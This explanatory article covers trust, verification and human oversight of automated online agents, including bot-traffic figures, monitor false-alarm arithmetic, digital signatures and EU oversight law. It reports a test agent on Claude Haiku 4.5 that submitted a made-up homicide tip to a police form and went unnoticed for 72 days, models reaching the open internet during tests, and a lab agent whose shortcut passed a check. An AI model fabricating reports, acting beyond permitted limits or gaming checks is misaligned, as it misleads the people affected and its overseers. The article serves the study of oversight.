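# Trust and verification in automated online systems: why oversight becomes hard as automation scales

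## What has to be trusted online when software does the acting

The field of trust and verification in automated online systems studies how far people can rely on software that posts, buys, moderates, reviews and answers on the internet, and what evidence should support that reliance. It draws on computer security, law and the philosophy of trust. Much of the difficulty is that such software acts far more often than any staff can watch. The field's newest topic is the *automated agent*, which is software that takes actions online for a person or organisation and chooses at least some of the steps itself. The person or organisation that runs an automated agent or system is its *operator*, and *human oversight* is whatever people do to watch, approve, correct or stop it.

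A minor incident from 2026 illustrates most of the problem. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, an automated agent running on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia Police Department site about unsolved homicides. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said that someone matching the description had been seen near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the agent left the name and contact fields empty.

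Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carried them out. The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but no rule covered ordinary forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports the police department's account that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the department on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police searched their records and found the submission only after Anthropic told them. It was marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

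The tip did little damage, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts it among several kinds of case with "minimal real-world impact". But people missed several chances to notice what had happened. The staff who received the tip saw only a few sentences and some blank fields, which an anonymous neighbour might also have sent, and the form accepted anonymous tips. The spam mark led to the right result, but officials have not explained how the tip came to be marked, and the mark prompted nobody to contact the sender. Anthropic had written the rules and ran the test, yet it took ten weeks to notice. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny also reports that new tooling blocked every one of the disclosed cases when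 Anthropic tried it on them. This is a reasonable first test, but a tool built after the cases were known should pass it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and two ways of checking

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures under the title *A Question of Trust*, has long argued for distinguishing trust from trustworthiness, which is more careful than saying that the police trusted the form too much or that Anthropic trusted its model too much. *Trust* is an attitude of relying on another party without being able to guarantee the result. *Trustworthiness* is a quality of the party relied on, which O'Neill takes to consist of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest clerks, so a campaign to raise trust has no obvious merit. O'Neill wants people to place their trust well, and for that they need evidence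 they can judge for themselves.

Software makes such evidence harder to get. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that people out of their depth usually say "I don't know", hedge or escalate, in ways their colleagues have learned to read, whereas current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds. Dykstra adds that an employee who approves a change can later be questioned and sanctioned, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged the surrounding system so that it does. Honesty in O'Neill's sense is also awkward to ask of a program, so part of the question becomes whether the company that runs the agent is competent, candid and reliable about what the agent does.

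Evidence about conduct comes from monitoring and verification, which people often confuse. *Monitoring* means observing what a system does, live or from records, and judging whether it is acceptable, as when someone reads an agent's log for signs of misconduct. Two competent people who monitor the same agent may disagree. *Verification* means testing a stated claim against evidence by a fixed procedure that gives every tester the same answer, such as checking that a downloaded file is identical to the one its publisher released. Verification scales well because a computer can repeat it millions of times and no tester has to rely on another's judgement. But no such procedure exists for many of the claims people care about, such as whether a witness really saw someone.

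### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most online verification relies on two mathematical tools, one of which is the *hash*, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns any input, from a single word to a whole film, into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives the same one. Someone who has only the fingerprint can therefore check whether a file has changed, but not who made it.

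*Digital signatures* serve that purpose. A signer generates a matching pair of numerical *keys*, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret key to make the signature, a code that others can check with the public key to confirm that the key's holder signed this exact message. The widely used RSA method can be illustrated with numbers small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the message's hash in this miniature version is 4.

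To sign, the key's holder raises the message's hash, 4, to the power 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A stranger who receives the message and signature raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the message so that its hash came to 5, the stranger would still have got 4 and would have known that something was wrong. With numbers this small, anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the protection lasts only as long as splitting them stays impractical.

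A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the message is true, that the signer meant well, or that the signer was the key's owner rather than a thief with a copy. The checker must also have learned from somewhere that the public key belongs to the company in question. If Anthropic had signed its test traffic and the police site had checked for signatures, the department could have complained in July, but the tip would still have been false.

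### How much of the web's traffic is automated

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, posted that bots had overtaken people online, sooner than he had predicted. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes the company's public tracker at 57.6 percent automated. *terms.txt* (2026), a paper on how websites might set terms for visiting agents, points out that this figure covers only requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a page's text and structure. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used the same Cloudflare data service but counted all requests, and found that 35.49 percent were automated from July to September 2026, up from 30.13 percent a year earlier. The two figures probably differ because a browser that opens one page for a person also makes separate requests for its images, scripts and fonts, while a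 program that collects pages often takes only the text.

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives a third figure for the automated share of traffic, more than 53 percent in 2025, up from 51 percent in 2024. Imperva counts every request to its customers, including requests from one program to another, and its customers are organisations with a reason to buy protection. Changes in labelling can also move the totals. Cloudflare's share for all requests averaged about 35 percent for most of September 2026 and nearly 40 percent in the last week, with a jump on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classes as automated, since actual traffic seldom shifts overnight in three countries at once.

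Most of these measurements come from firms that sell defences against bots. Imperva is one, and *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), a study of how such defences distort research on the web, lists Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security as others. Each firm measures only the sites that use its services and benefits from an alarming total. Their figures may still be accurate, and few outsiders see as much traffic. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the overall level, between a third and somewhat over half, depending on the count.

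Only a small share of AI traffic comes from agents that carry out tasks. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises HUMAN Security's analysis of more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025, in which agents acting in a browser made up about 1.7 percent of the traffic that AI systems generated and programs gathering training data made up 68 percent. AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2 percent of requests for HTML pages that year, according to Cloudflare (2025). But traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year, to about eighty times its earlier level, according to HUMAN Security (Fortune, 2026). Human traffic grew by around 3 percent over 2025.

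Most receiving sites are unprepared, so the Philadelphia form was not unusual. DataDome, another seller of bot defences, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3 percent let all ten through.

### Ten million actions a day

None of these measurements gives the number of harmful automated actions, so this example uses an imaginary service that handles 10 million automated actions a day, such as posts, purchases and form submissions. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the service handles 1,000 harmful actions a day. The share of all actions that are in fact harmful is called the *base rate*.

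The service employs 500 reviewers, who each check 400 actions in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. Together they check 200,000 actions, 2 percent of the total. If they choose actions at random, they see about 20 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so each reviewer sees a harmful action about once every 25 working days.

A modest random sample is enough to estimate how much harm passes through. If reviewers find 20 harmful actions in 200,000, the operator learns that the true rate is around 0.5 to 1.5 per 10,000, since chance alone would seldom push the count below 11 or above 29. But random review does almost nothing to stop the harm, because 980 harmful actions a day still go unseen.

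The usual remedy is an *automated monitor*, software that evaluates other software's actions or users' posts and allows, blocks or escalates them. A monitor can let a harmful action through (a *miss*) or flag or block a harmless one (a *false alarm*). Suppose 1,000 of 10 million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. It flags 950 harmful actions and 99,990 harmless ones, so about 1 in 106 of its flags is for a harmful action.

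A monitor that correctly clears 99 percent of harmless actions can still be wrong about most of the actions it flags if harmful actions are rare enough. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so this share is small. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, about half of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Operators can trade misses against false alarms by changing the alarm threshold, but they cannot set the base rate.

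The arrangement still works at this volume. Flagged actions take up about half of the 500 reviewers' capacity. If the reviewers recognise every harmful action they see, which is a generous assumption, they catch 950 a day, compared with 20 under random review. Traffic then grows tenfold while the number of reviewers stays the same.

| | 10 million actions a day | 100 million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
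| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions that 500 reviewers can check | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions that random review meets | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful actions that the monitor flags | 950 | 9,500 |
| Harmless actions that the monitor flags | 99,990 | 999,900 |
| Flags compared with review capacity | about half | about five times |

Random review still finds 20 harmful actions, now out of a total of 10,000. The monitor is as accurate as before, but reviewers can check only a fifth of its flags. If they check those in no particular order, they find about 1,880 harmful actions, or 19 percent of the total, down from 95 percent. To keep up, the service would need about 2,500 reviewers, or it would have to let the monitor block actions without human review, which would stop about a million harmless actions a day.

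Real base rates can be far lower than 1 in 10,000. After learning that some of its models had reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar events. It found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The count covers one narrow type of event and includes only what the search caught. But at that rate, a monitor with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag more than a million harmless transcripts for each real incident.

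### What a check can address

If people cannot inspect everything, trust has to rest on other evidence, and different kinds of evidence establish different things. Some evidence shows who sent a request. A scheme called Web Bot Auth, for example, lets a site identify the operator behind a request by checking its signature against a register of public keys. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that this does not establish what is acting, because a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity, just as a program can use a person's password.

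Whether a person is behind an account or a message is therefore a separate question. A site might ask for a *credential*, a signed statement about someone or something that its holder can show to others. But a check that made witnesses give their names would scare some of them away from a police tip line.

Two tools help establish where a text, picture or video came from, regardless of who delivers it. A *provenance record* is signed information attached to a file that gives its origin and edits. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in the content that software can later recognise. A few sentences in a web form have no file to carry a record and little room for a pattern.

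The last thing to establish is what a system did or could do. Logs provide evidence of what it did. As for what it could do, an operator can limit an agent's powers in advance, and hardware can supply an *attestation*, a signed report of which program it is running. In the Philadelphia case, a technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the tip, whatever the model wrote, whereas proof of who sent it would only have shortened the delay. None of these kinds of checks could have established whether a witness had seen someone on that street.

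People who work on these problems disagree about which kind of evidence should matter most. Some would base trust on checks that anyone can run, such as signatures and enforced limits, because these take almost no effort to repeat and do not depend on anybody's vigilance. Others would base it on people and institutions that answer for outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* leans toward this view, calling for records that trace an agent's actions back to whoever authorised them and for permissions that someone can withdraw. A third group would rely on automated monitors, arguing that only software can keep pace with software and that much harmful conduct breaks no rule anyone could have written in advance.

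## The case for checks that do not depend on watching

Some people want trust to rest on checks that anyone can run, such as signed web requests, public logs that outsiders can inspect, and mathematical proofs that a computer ran a program correctly. Their argument starts from the mismatch between the amount of traffic and the number of staff available to watch it.

1. The number of automated actions grows with computing power, while the number that people can review grows only with staff.
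2. People who watch a system often find harm after it has happened.
3. A mechanical check, such as testing a digital signature, costs almost nothing per action and gives everyone who runs it the same answer.
4. Trust in automated systems should therefore rest on mechanical checks and not on watching.

The conclusion also requires that people be able to write down what they care about as a claim that a machine can check. Supporters do not always state this premise, and most of the serious disagreement is about it.

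The stated premises are better supported, though they don't all favour mechanical checks in particular. The limit on staff is real as long as people do the reviewing, but it is an equally good reason to use automated monitors. The premise about late discovery holds for the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic noticed after 72 days. It doesn't hold for a clerk who approves each payment before it leaves the bank, because that review is slow but happens in time. Mechanical checks give everyone the same answer, whereas two companies' automated monitors may judge the same action differently.

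### What one check costs

eBATS is a project that measures the speed of cryptographic software. eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026) gives timings for a laptop processor from 2012. Checking a short message signed with Ed25519, a common signature method, took a median of 215,120 processor cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, that is about 0.12 milliseconds. In the 30 seconds that a reviewer might spend on one action, a single core of this old laptop can check about 250,000 signatures.

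The imaginary service with 10 million actions a day could therefore check a signature on every action in about 20 minutes on that one core. People spending 30 seconds on each action would need more than 10,000 eight-hour shifts. If traffic grew tenfold, the laptop would finish in about three hours and 20 minutes. Faster setups have existed for years. *Ed25519* (Bernstein, Duif and colleagues, 2017) reports that a four-core processor from around 2010 could verify 71,000 signatures a second by checking them in batches.

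A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures, so companies are preparing to replace Ed25519 with a method called ML-DSA. Sources differ on whether this will make checking faster or slower. In a comparison Cloudflare published in mid-2026, the smallest version of ML-DSA took about three-quarters as long to verify as Ed25519. On the 2012 laptop, eBATS measured Dilithium2, the design behind that version, at 406,559 cycles, nearly twice as many as Ed25519. The results probably differ because of the processors and software used, but the difference hardly matters, since even the slower check takes under a quarter of a millisecond. Size is a bigger burden, because an ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so 10 million of them would fill about 24 gigabytes instead of 0.6.

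These figures compare the prices of two different services. A reviewer tries to decide whether an action is harmful, while the laptop checks only that a certain key signed a certain message. People also have to confirm who owns each key and cancel stolen ones. That work grows with the number of operators rather than the number of actions, so the saving is still very large.

### Szabo on the expense of human institutions

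Nick Szabo gave the argument its best-known form in *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* (2017). Szabo, who had earlier designed bit gold, a forerunner of Bitcoin, defines *social scalability* as an institution's ability to overcome the limits of human minds that restrict how many people, and how varied a group, can take part. Unaided, people can maintain close relations with about 150 others. Money, law and written records let far larger groups cooperate because participants don't have to know and judge one another.

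Computers can extend this through what Szabo calls *trust minimisation*, which means reducing participants' exposure to harmful behaviour by each other, outsiders and intermediaries. In Bitcoin, many computers keep copies of the same payment record, called a *blockchain*, and check each other's work, so the system does not need a bank's accountants and investigators to keep the record accurate. Szabo estimated that Bitcoin's specialised hardware used more than 500 megawatts of electricity, yet Bitcoin handled fewer payments per second than Visa. He thought the trade-off was worthwhile because "humans are far more expensive than computers" and the gap widens every year.

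Some mechanical checks are expensive. Testing a signature costs almost nothing, but getting strangers to agree on a single record with nobody in charge was very expensive. Szabo argues that it is still better to spend money on electricity than on salaries, and Bitcoin's record as of 2017 gave his argument some support. Bitcoin had run for eight years with almost no financial loss on the blockchain itself. Thieves had meanwhile taken large sums from the exchanges and other services around it, which ran on ordinary web servers. The blockchain's checks did not protect coins that customers kept at an exchange.

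Szabo acknowledges in the essay that there is "no such thing as a fully trustless institution or technology", and that a blockchain preserves lies as well as truths. Users still depend on the developers who maintain the software and on the owners of the most powerful machines. Money is also an unusually favourable case, because the record itself shows whether an account holds enough coins for a payment. Few other questions about online conduct can be settled from the record alone.

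### Verifiable claims about AI companies

Claims about how a company builds AI are much harder to settle. By 2020, AI companies were publishing ethical principles that outsiders had no means of testing. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), 59 researchers from OpenAI, universities and other institutes proposed that companies make *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. They deliberately chose a looser standard than a fixed procedure that gives every tester the same answer, because they were dealing with claims that nobody could prove outright.

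Their examples vary widely in how easy they are to check. A company might promise to follow its published rules for handling data, and an inspector with access to the right records could make a fair attempt to test that. It might also promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests", but it is hard to imagine what record would show whether it had done so.

Brundage and colleagues wanted to make companies' statements testable, but they expected people to do much of the testing. Some of their ten recommendations are close to mechanical checks, such as secure hardware, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and audit trails that record how a system was built and run. But four are institutional: outside audits, exercises to find ways a system could be misused, rewards for reporting flaws, and the sharing of incidents. They called such measures foundational because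 people are ultimately responsible for AI development, and they conceded in a footnote that "Not all important claims admit verification".

Six years later, some of the same researchers proposed relying even more on people. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Outsiders today therefore still have to take much of a leading company's safety claims on its word. Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so Brundage and colleagues want software to keep checking the parts that change fastest.

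### An economic model of scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the contrast between computing power and staff into an economic model. The cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of having a person check the result, which is mostly what they mean by "verify", stays tied to human time. They write it as

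*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *S* is the checker's experience, *w* is the checker's wage, and *t* is how long a mistake takes to come to light. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years, during which somebody remains responsible for it.

Experienced people check faster but charge more. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring a more experienced expert makes each check more expensive. Suppose wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then earns eight times as much and needs a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much. A firm will pay only so much to check a task. When the agent is cheap and checking its work would exceed that budget, the firm gains by using the agent unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone".

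Signatures, tamper-evident logs and attestations make it easier to find out which model acted, with what data and with whose permission. This removes part of the work of checking, so people can check some tasks that would otherwise take too many resources. Catalini and colleagues also point out that people can often check an answer without being able to specify how to produce it. For example, a mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how an AI system found it.

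The model contains no measurements of what checking costs, and its bleakest result, in which the share of work that people can check shrinks towards zero, depends on the assumption that human experience declines as automation spreads. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as running a software test, the model reclassifies that check as ordinary production. Human checking then includes only what machines cannot yet do, so it's not surprising that it stays scarce. Still, the classification shows that automating the easy checks leaves people with the hard ones, which enthusiasts for mechanical checks can miss. Catalini and colleagues expect those people to rely on sampling and triage because they cannot keep pace with the volume.

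### Six grounds on which one agent might trust another

When automated agents deal with each other, there may be no staff watching at either end. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six bases for trust across proposed technical standards for such dealings. The standards include A2A, which Google introduced to let agents find and message each other; AP2, which Google, PayPal and others introduced for payments; and ERC-8004, a proposal for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain.

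| Basis for trust | Example | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Brief: a signed credential | A certificate confirming which website a browser has reached | Conduct after the issuer signed it, and mistakes by the issuer |
| Claim: what an agent says about itself | The profile in which an A2A agent lists its skills | Whether the profile is true |
| Proof: cryptographic evidence | An attestation that an agent ran a particular program | Whether the program does anything worthwhile |
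| Stake: a deposit that misconduct forfeits | Money that checkers under ERC-8004 lose if they approve faulty work | Harm that nobody detects, and attackers willing to pay |
| Reputation: a record of past dealings | Buyers' ratings of sellers in an online shop | First offences, newcomers and dishonest ratings |
| Constraint: limits on what an agent can do | An AP2 shopping agent that never handles the customer's card details | Harmful content sent through a permitted channel |

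Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would start by assuming as little trust as possible, require proofs and deposits for actions that could do serious damage, and use reputation only as a supplement. They warn that proofs, the most rigorous option, "guarantee integrity, not alignment", meaning that an agent can prove it carried out an instruction correctly even if the instruction was harmful. Hu and Rong compared the designs of these standards, not records of how agents behaved under them, so their comparison identifies gaps but doesn't show how often each one matters.

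Not all six checks fit the original argument, because much of the trust between machines still depends on someone's judgement. Proofs and enforced limits come closest to giving every tester the same answer. Reputation depends on customers reporting honestly, and a deposit deters misconduct only if someone can establish who was at fault. The signature on a credential is easy to check, but the credential's value depends on how carefully the issuer investigated before signing.

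### Replacing people or relieving them

Supporters of mechanical checks sometimes conflate the strong claim that checks can replace human monitoring with the modest claim that checks should handle routine cases and leave people the ones that need judgement. Szabo comes closest to the strong claim, but only for money, hoping that an army of computers can do the work of many banking bureaucrats. Even there, Szabo would leave wrongful payments to the courts, which could order the recipient to return the money.

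Hu and Rong make the modest claim that checks should become stricter as the stakes rise. An agent that only reads public information could proceed with a credential and its own description of itself. For high-stakes actions, they would have machines demand strong evidence each time and people review only the exceptions. Where lives are at risk, they would have people approve or supervise the action in addition to every other safeguard.

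The modest claim is much easier to defend, but growing traffic is still a problem for it. Suppose mechanical checks settle 99 percent of the imaginary service's 10 million daily actions. That leaves 100,000 for people, which 500 reviewers can manage comfortably if together they can handle 200,000 a day. At 100 million actions a day, the same checks leave a million, five times what the reviewers can handle. To keep up, the checks would have to settle 99.8 percent. Relieving people of routine work therefore only delays the point at which they fall behind, unless the checks keep covering a larger share of the actions.

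For a check to settle the matter, passing it must be reason enough to let the action go ahead. Confirming that a payment is within a limit the customer signed may be enough, but confirming that an unknown operator's signature is valid is not, however quickly a laptop can do it.

### Whether people can write down what they care about

The Philadelphia police could not have used a key or log to find out whether someone had really seen a suspect, and the same limit applies in ordinary commerce. Suppose a customer signs an instruction that lets an agent spend up to $300 on a flight. Under AP2, the airline can verify the customer's authorisation before it issues the ticket, but not whether the agent understood which city the customer meant.

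Operators routinely measure a checkable stand-in for the thing that matters. But under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to become very good at satisfying whatever their operators measure while missing what the operators wanted. They think the danger is greatest where real failures take years to appear, because good short-term figures can hide them. A stand-in that works well in its first month may therefore work badly later, even if no one has changed it.

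Supporters reply that nobody needs to write down everything they care about. Often it is enough to find a narrower rule that a machine can enforce and that makes the harm impossible. No mechanical check can enforce "submit no false tips", but one can easily enforce "submit no forms", which would have stopped the tip. People still have to decide which rules to adopt, but they judge each rule once instead of judging every action, so their work no longer grows in step with traffic. This seems to me the best argument for mechanical checks, better than the speed of signatures.

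Bans and caps work best where they have few drawbacks and where the danger lies in the type of action, such as making payments, deleting data or publishing private information.

Limiting an agent's powers works less well when the danger is in the content of a permitted message. An agent whose job is to book appointments can't do it under a ban on forms, and a rule that allows forms will also allow some false ones. Hu and Rong accept that such limits cannot deal with harmful content in an allowed channel unless something else examines the content. Rule-writers also overlook things, as Anthropic did with ordinary web forms, and somebody had to notice the result before anyone could write the missing rule.

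## The case for people and institutions that answer for outcomes

Some people would base trust on human judgement and on institutions that answer for results. Their argument starts from the gaps in rules. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart thought no drafter could settle all such questions in advance, so somebody has to decide each case as it comes up. Anthropic's rules for its test agent had this kind of gap for ordinary web forms, and a more careful drafter would have closed it but left others.

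A fixed check can also pass work that a competent person would reject. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tests automated agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and counted as correct. The team found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. They could now write a check for it, but someone who knew how to do the analysis had to recognize the mistake first.

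People affected by a decision often need someone who can hear them and change it. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the government cancelled exams. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Proof that the software had followed its specification would not have resolved the students' complaint, which was about the specification itself. A student whose grade had dropped because of her school's past results needed a person with the power to raise it. After protests by people who knew who was responsible, ministers abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after the A-level results came out.

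A person or institution also has to answer for what an agent does, because software can't pay compensation or lose a licence. As Dykstra observed, an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for that. The operator is the obvious candidate, since it chose to use the agent, profits from it and can withdraw it. An operator that expects to pay for the harm its agent does has a reason to look for gaps in its own rules before anyone else finds them.

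Supporters of human oversight disagree mostly about whether people decide well and whether a person assigned to oversee a system can change what it does. The arguments above do not prove either.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

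- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

When software identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

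Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 will not cover many of the agents now active online, because shopping or filling in forms for a user does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

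Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

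The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" at the end.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, where member governments negotiate, proposed keeping the prohibition. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise would loosen the contract exception, letting a company rely on it even where a person could have made the decision. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*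 reports that governments settled their overall position in October, but that negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to do the same. The 2018 text therefore still applies.

Article 14 provides for a person to oversee the system while it runs, whether or not anyone complains. Article 22 lets the affected person ask for a human to review the decision, which helps only people who know that software decided their case.

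### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that companies too often treat the mere presence of a person as a safeguard. Many agents come with a pause button and with *approval prompts*, each of which is a request that a person allow one action before the software carries it out. Neither helps someone who can't tell when to refuse. On their account, effective oversight has four components:

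- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result.
- **Control:** the overseer can restrict the agent's tools and data, forbid some actions and require permission for others.
- **Timely intervention:** the overseer can pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors compound.

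Intervention depends on the other three, yet Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents mostly provide for intervention, and sometimes control. A confirmation prompt often takes little effort to build, much less than a record of the agent's work that overseers can understand.

A complete record can be too long to use. In a study cited by Passi and Singh, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, leaving a log of 7,230 words. Few users would read something the length of a research paper to check the names of two cities.

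Passi and Singh would rather give overseers a few well-chosen cues. A researcher at the laboratory showed them one for an analysis of how flies walk. It plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the lines should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The researcher can see this in seconds. But even a good cue misses some errors. The plot can still look right when the agent has attached every label one video frame too early or too late, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

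Passi and Singh propose that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also propose that operators name the people who can halt an agent or revoke its access, give them time and training for the job, and secure in advance the right to inspect a supplier's logs. The laboratory cases persuasively illustrate how errors get past people, but they don't measure how many more errors a team catches once it has all four components. Scientists who test agents for a living are also probably more attentive than most users.

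### Reviewers without the power or the motive to object

The EDPS addresses the same problem by listing twelve assumptions that it considers too optimistic. The two about technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over to a person when it encounters something unusual. Most of the others are about how people and systems work together, such as the assumptions that reviewers have the authority to disagree, that explanations always improve review, and that human review can make up for a defective system. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it.

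Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Officially, advisers supervised every classification and could override it. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

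In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff lacked the motive to review automated decisions carefully. Software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices, which staff were supposed to review. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the software, but management set targets for the volume of notices and many processed them without proper review.

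Passi and Singh's four components do not fit Robodebt well because they leave out wanting to do the job properly. The EDPS instead uses four requirements from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions". Intentions matter here because more information and a better override button would have done little for staff whose managers rewarded speed.

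The EDPS picked these cases because oversight failed in them, and reports leave out the mistakes that clerks quietly correct, so the cases can't show how often oversight fails. Experiments on reviewers are better evidence of failure rates. The cases do show that a written duty to review is poor evidence that anyone is reviewing.

### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even when an organisation supplies the information, authority and incentives, overseeing agents can erode the abilities that oversight requires. (Passi co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.) They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, but deprives them of the practice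 that would prepare them.

With agents, the decline might begin when a programmer hands over the coding and so writes less code. The agent sends a stream of approval prompts, nearly all for harmless steps, and the programmer may start approving them without much thought. When the agent makes a serious mistake, the programmer then has to take over a plan they have not been following while out of practice at coding.

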